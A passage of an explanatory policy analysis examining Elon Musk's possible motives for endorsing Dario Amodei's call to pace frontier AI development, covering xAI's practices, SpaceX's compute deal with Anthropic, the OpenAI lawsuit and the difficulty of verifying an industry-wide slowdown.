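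The rule is fairly easy to follow. xAI used Grok 4.5 to improve part of the training of Grok 4.6, which it released five weeks later. Waiting two weeks before using Grok 4.5 this way might have delayed the release little or not at all. The wait may be useful mainly because it gives staff a fixed time to examine a model before it influences the next one. xAI has announced no such wait, and Musk's hope that Grok 5 will be the world's best AI engineer suggests that he wants Grok doing this work as soon as it can.

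Anthropic has delayed the start of its next training run from November 2026 to January 2027. Stanton quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and "the quality of its alignment". He added that no incident had prompted the delay.

A delay of about two months is short compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes a slowdown will provide, and the public is relying mainly on his account of the reason for it. Still, xAI has no record of delaying for that kind of reason. Musk's delays that autumn were for engineering, and he used the time to try to make Grok more capable.

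OpenAI is a weaker comparison. Altman postponed its stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reports. The delay spares OpenAI some of the shareholder pressure that Musk warned about in 2017, but it doesn't slow the models, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

Amodei expects good practice to spread partly through recruitment. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a safety measure to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the measure. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but doubts that the overall trade-off is worthwhile, because Anthropic's attempt to lead also encourages its competitors to race. So far, xAI fits Mowshowitz's worry better than Amodei's hope. It has spent heavily to catch up with Anthropic's models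 and has not publicly copied Anthropic's use of evaluators, its waiting period or its delay.

Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects could endanger the public even if all the others behave safely. So he wants the five principles to bind everyone.

A law is unlikely to bind xAI soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Trump's administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. Unless enough Republicans join Democrats to override a veto, Musk will remain free to decide how much of Amodei's plan xAI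 follows.

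## Why would a developer that is behind support a slowdown?

Musk publicly agreed with an essay in favor of slowing down the whole industry, while his own company trails Anthropic and OpenAI and is spending heavily to catch up. Four explanations are plausible, and he would behave differently under each.

| Explanation | What Musk would do if it were true |
|---|---|
| He believes the warning | Repeat it for years, even when it is inconvenient, and act on it at xAI |
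| He wants xAI to catch up | Back limits that hold the leaders and leave xAI free to grow |
| He would slow down if everyone did | Keep racing for now, but offer to slow if his rivals do and let outsiders check |
| Agreeing cost him nothing | Promise nothing, and go quiet once agreement became expensive |

More than one of these explanations may be true. Musk could fully believe the warning and also see that a slowdown would benefit him.

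### Does he believe the warning?

Musk probably believes that AI is dangerous. He was warning about it more than eight years before he founded xAI, and he repeated the warning in September 2026 on the day Trump called it a hoax. It would be strange to fake a belief that early and for so long.

But a person who fears AI doesn't necessarily want to slow it down. If Musk thinks someone will build uncontrollable AI whatever he does, the fear gives him a reason to build it first, as he reportedly told Cursor's staff in August. Landymore points out that Musk didn't even claim, as his rivals usually do, that his own company can be trusted to build it safely. xAI's safety practices also suggest that he doesn't fear AI enough to change how he runs the company.

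### Would a limit help xAI catch up?

The answer depends on who has to obey the slowdown. This invented example measures progress in points, though real AI progress can't be measured so neatly. The leading developer has 100 capability points and the follower has 94. Each gains 2 points a month, so the follower needs three months to reach the leader's current score. The table gives the leader's score first.

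| Rule | After 3 months | After 6 months | Follower's lag after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 106 and 100 | 112 and 106 | 3 months |
| Leader may gain only 1 point a month | 103 and 100 | 106 and 106 | None |
| Both may gain only 1 point a month | 103 and 97 | 106 and 100 | 6 months |
| Nobody may go above 100 points | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 | None |

If the rule limits only the leader, the follower gains a point on it every month and catches up in six months. If the rule limits both, the gap stays at 6 points, but the follower now needs six months to reach the leader's current level, twice as long as before. The leader can therefore sell the better product for longer.

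The last rule formally applies to every developer, but for the first three months it stops only the leader, because the follower is still below the threshold. The 2023 pause letter set a similar threshold, which is partly why critics accused Musk of wanting time to catch up.

How much a developer that is behind would gain from a slowdown therefore depends on which developers it limits. Amodei wants limits across the whole industry, which would be closer to the third row than the second. xAI would then have little hope of catching up by obeying the rule, but it might still save money, since racing is expensive. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's capital spending was $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

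Musk has not acted much like someone trying to hold back the leaders. He didn't ask for a limit on anyone's progress when he explained his post, and in July, when xAI was also behind, he argued against stopping AI.

Musk's proposal that rival labs test each other's models would suit a lab that is behind. xAI would probably learn more from a week or two with the leading labs' unreleased models than those labs would learn from Grok. Testers can learn a lot about what a competitor has achieved without copying anything.

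### What SpaceX earns from Anthropic

Musk is also one of Anthropic's suppliers, as both companies have confirmed. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, xAI's older data centre in Memphis. This gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips.

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for computing capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, with a reduced fee for the first two months. Either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. SpaceX disclosed these terms in the filing for its stock market listing, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces the passage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports the total.

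The money matters a great deal to SpaceX. On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) said new agreements to rent out compute added $1.6 billion to its second-quarter revenue. One buyer, which the company's accounts call "Customer B", provided 19.5% of that quarter's revenue, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. That is about $1.5 billion, and the buyer is almost certainly Anthropic.

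SpaceX's AI revenue then nearly tripled to $7.56 billion in the third quarter, Gerut reports. If Anthropic paid the full fee from July, it provided $3.75 billion, or about half of that AI revenue and about a quarter of SpaceX's total revenue.

When Musk wrote "Dario is right", he was agreeing with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a very large customer. Earlier in 2026, Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". After the deal, he wrote that he had spent time with its team and "no one set off my evil detector", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. The contract gave him a reason to stay on good terms with Amodei, but no public evidence links the contract to his post.

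SpaceX's deal to rent chips to Anthropic weakens the idea that Musk's overriding aim is to slow the leaders. He could have left the chips idle, but he rented them to the company he most needed to catch. SpaceX's prospectus called this a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", as quoted in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Musk could also end the deal with 90 days' notice, which would hurt Anthropic more than any post on X. The damage would be immediate, but it might not last, because Anthropic has other large compute deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Fluidstack. SpaceX was still leasing to Anthropic in October.

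The deal is no easier to reconcile with a sincere wish for a slowdown. SpaceX makes money from the industry's demand for chips. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors in August that the company expected the compute shortage to continue and the new capacity it was building to pay for itself in less than a year. A slowdown that eased the shortage would reduce that income. Pacing as Amodei defines it might not, since companies could keep buying chips, and Anthropic planned to use the Colossus capacity mainly to run Claude for subscribers.

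Musk also has a personal stake. SpaceX told investors before its June listing that most of its value would come from AI. An agreement he signed at the time bars him from selling his shares until 2027. If investors concluded that xAI had to slow down, he would bear much of the loss.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk's motives toward OpenAI are easier to suspect. He sued the company, arguing that its commercial arm had unlawfully enriched itself through the nonprofit he helped found. OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the suit was a tactic to slow a competitor. Musk denied this, but according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, the timing of his filings did little to dispel the suspicion.

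Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, when a jury found unanimously that he had sued too late. The judge said she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot because there was so much evidence for that finding, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk announced an appeal and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". He has a point, since the jurors answered questions only about the deadline, not about his main accusation, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

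The verdict therefore doesn't show why he sued. Musk must have known that a win could badly damage a competitor, but he may also have felt cheated by a charity he had helped to found. Even if he sued to hurt OpenAI, the suit is weak evidence of why he wrote his post. A shared slowdown would also limit xAI and Anthropic, so it would be a clumsy way to hurt OpenAI.

### Wanting a limit and racing anyway

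Musk could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still build as fast as he can, because he faces the same prisoner's dilemma as his rivals. Each company is better off going fast whatever the others do, since speed lets it get ahead of slow rivals and keep up with fast ones.

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff without making the world much safer, because its rivals will build the dangerous model anyway.

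A promise to slow down together doesn't solve the problem unless each company can tell whether the others are keeping it. In the invented example, both developers might promise to gain only 1 point a month while the follower secretly keeps gaining 2. If the leader finds out after a month, the follower has gained one extra point and the deal ends. If the leader takes six months to notice, the follower has already caught up.

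Fast, reliable checks make cheating less rewarding, and honest companies no longer have to race in case somebody else is cheating. Satellite photographs can show a new data centre, but not what its owner is training inside. Embedded evaluators could see that, which makes them useful to a company that wants a common limit but doesn't trust its competitors.

Checks aren't always enough. A company may think breaking the deal is worth it even if everyone finds out, so a penalty may be needed too. Countries have the same problem. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making AI safe would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the United States' lead over China. He therefore thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States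 was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

Lifland works on forecasts and policy at the AI Futures Project and doesn't run an AI developer, so he would give up less under the plan than Musk would. But he says what he would do if the other side cooperated and if it refused, and Musk has never been that specific about xAI.

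Some of Musk's record fits the idea that he would slow down if everyone did. In 2017 he asked for a regulator that could slow every company, and he later backed a California safety bill that could have covered xAI. He also signed the White House Accord when his main rivals did.

As far as anyone has reported, Musk has not offered to accept a limit on the day that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accept it, and he has not let evaluators into xAI. Letting them in now would make a later agreement easier to check and wouldn't require him to delay any models. Someone who truly wanted a common limit would have good reasons to do both.

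### Did agreeing cost him anything?

Musk gave up almost nothing by writing the post. Grech makes this argument most forcefully, and the post's wording supports him because it contains no promise that xAI could break.

Grech contrasts this with the harm Anthropic has suffered for its principles. In February it refused a Pentagon contract that would have authorised the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labelled it a "supply chain risk", and Trump banned it from federal systems. The harm was real, but it came months before Amodei's essay and from a different dispute, so it is better evidence that Amodei will risk the government's anger than that calling for a slowdown harms a developer.

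Musk might also lose government contracts if he fought the president over pacing. SpaceX said it won more than $6 billion in US government contracts in the second quarter of 2026, in support of major Space Force programmes. That risk could be one reason Musk didn't defend a slower pace after Trump attacked it, but it may equally be that he had never favoured that part of the essay.

The best reply to Grech is that people also say what they believe when doing so requires no sacrifice. Such a statement is weak evidence of commitment, but it isn't evidence of dishonesty. Musk also returned to the subject two days later with warnings. The post required little of him, which explains why he could write it so casually but not why he agreed with Amodei instead of ignoring him.

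### The same suspicion of Amodei and Altman

The leading companies also have a motive to support a slowdown. In the invented example, a limit on both developers doubles the time by which the leader is ahead. Amodei says he wants a slowdown that lets developers keep their commercial advantage, and he acknowledges that his past support for regulation has led people to accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning shaping the rules to benefit itself.

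Dave Karpf (2026), who has spent years criticizing technology executives' manifestos, makes that accusation in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He thinks Amodei, unlike Altman or Musk, believes what he writes. But he argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to go public. If Amodei were worried enough, Karpf writes, he would have delayed the share sale.

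Karpf's main objection is to letting the industry set its own pace, however sincere its leaders are. In response to Amodei's comparison with banking, he says that supervisors inside banks have influence only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the money would eventually apply for one of those jobs, and would have little reason to annoy a future employer.

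Amodei gave part of the best reply in November. In his second essay he wrote that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a dangerous model. He proposed laws that would let the government block such a model, rather than asking the public to trust the industry. This doesn't answer the point about salaries. A law can still favour the company that suggested it, but a rule that binds every developer can be good even if Anthropic supports it.

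Karpf is too quick to doubt Musk's sincerity. Musk has warned about AI for twelve years, which is reason enough to think he believes at least some of what he says about it. Karpf's objection to self-regulation applies more directly to Musk, because nobody could fine a company that ignored the results of the rival testing he proposes.

Other critics see business reasons for the sudden interest in pacing. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Ben Thompson (2026) allows that the leaders may be sincere but thinks a slower pace would also help them strategically by giving them time to reduce the "overhangs" that advancing models create. In AI, an overhang usually means ability or computing power that has built up faster than people have put it to use. Companies with the strongest models would gain the most from time to turn them into products. xAI would gain less because it is still trying to build a model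 as good as theirs.

In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Reed Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models "may not be the best sales pitch". This would make sense for Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both looking to list on the stock market and would have to justify their spending to new shareholders. It fits Musk badly because SpaceX had already listed, it makes money from other companies' demand for compute, and analysts expect its capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to almost $200 billion in 2028.

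Critics can find a selfish reason for a slowdown whether a company is ahead or behind, so it is more useful to look at what each executive has given up. Amodei has let evaluators into Anthropic and delayed a training run by about two months. Altman has postponed OpenAI's listing and brought in assessors, though with less access than he promised. These sacrifices are small compared with what the companies stand to earn, and both companies still lead xAI. Musk has not announced a comparable sacrifice.
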